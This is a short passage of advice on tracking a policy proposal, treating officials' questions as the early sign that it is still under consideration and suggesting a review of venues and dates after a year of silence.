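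Many decisions will take longer than the first year. Until then, the best early sign that a proposal is still being considered is that officials ask questions about it, because they seldom spend time on one they have dismissed. If nobody has asked any in twelve months, the person should find out whether the proposal was wrong, late or sent to the wrong office, and then score the venues again with the new dates.
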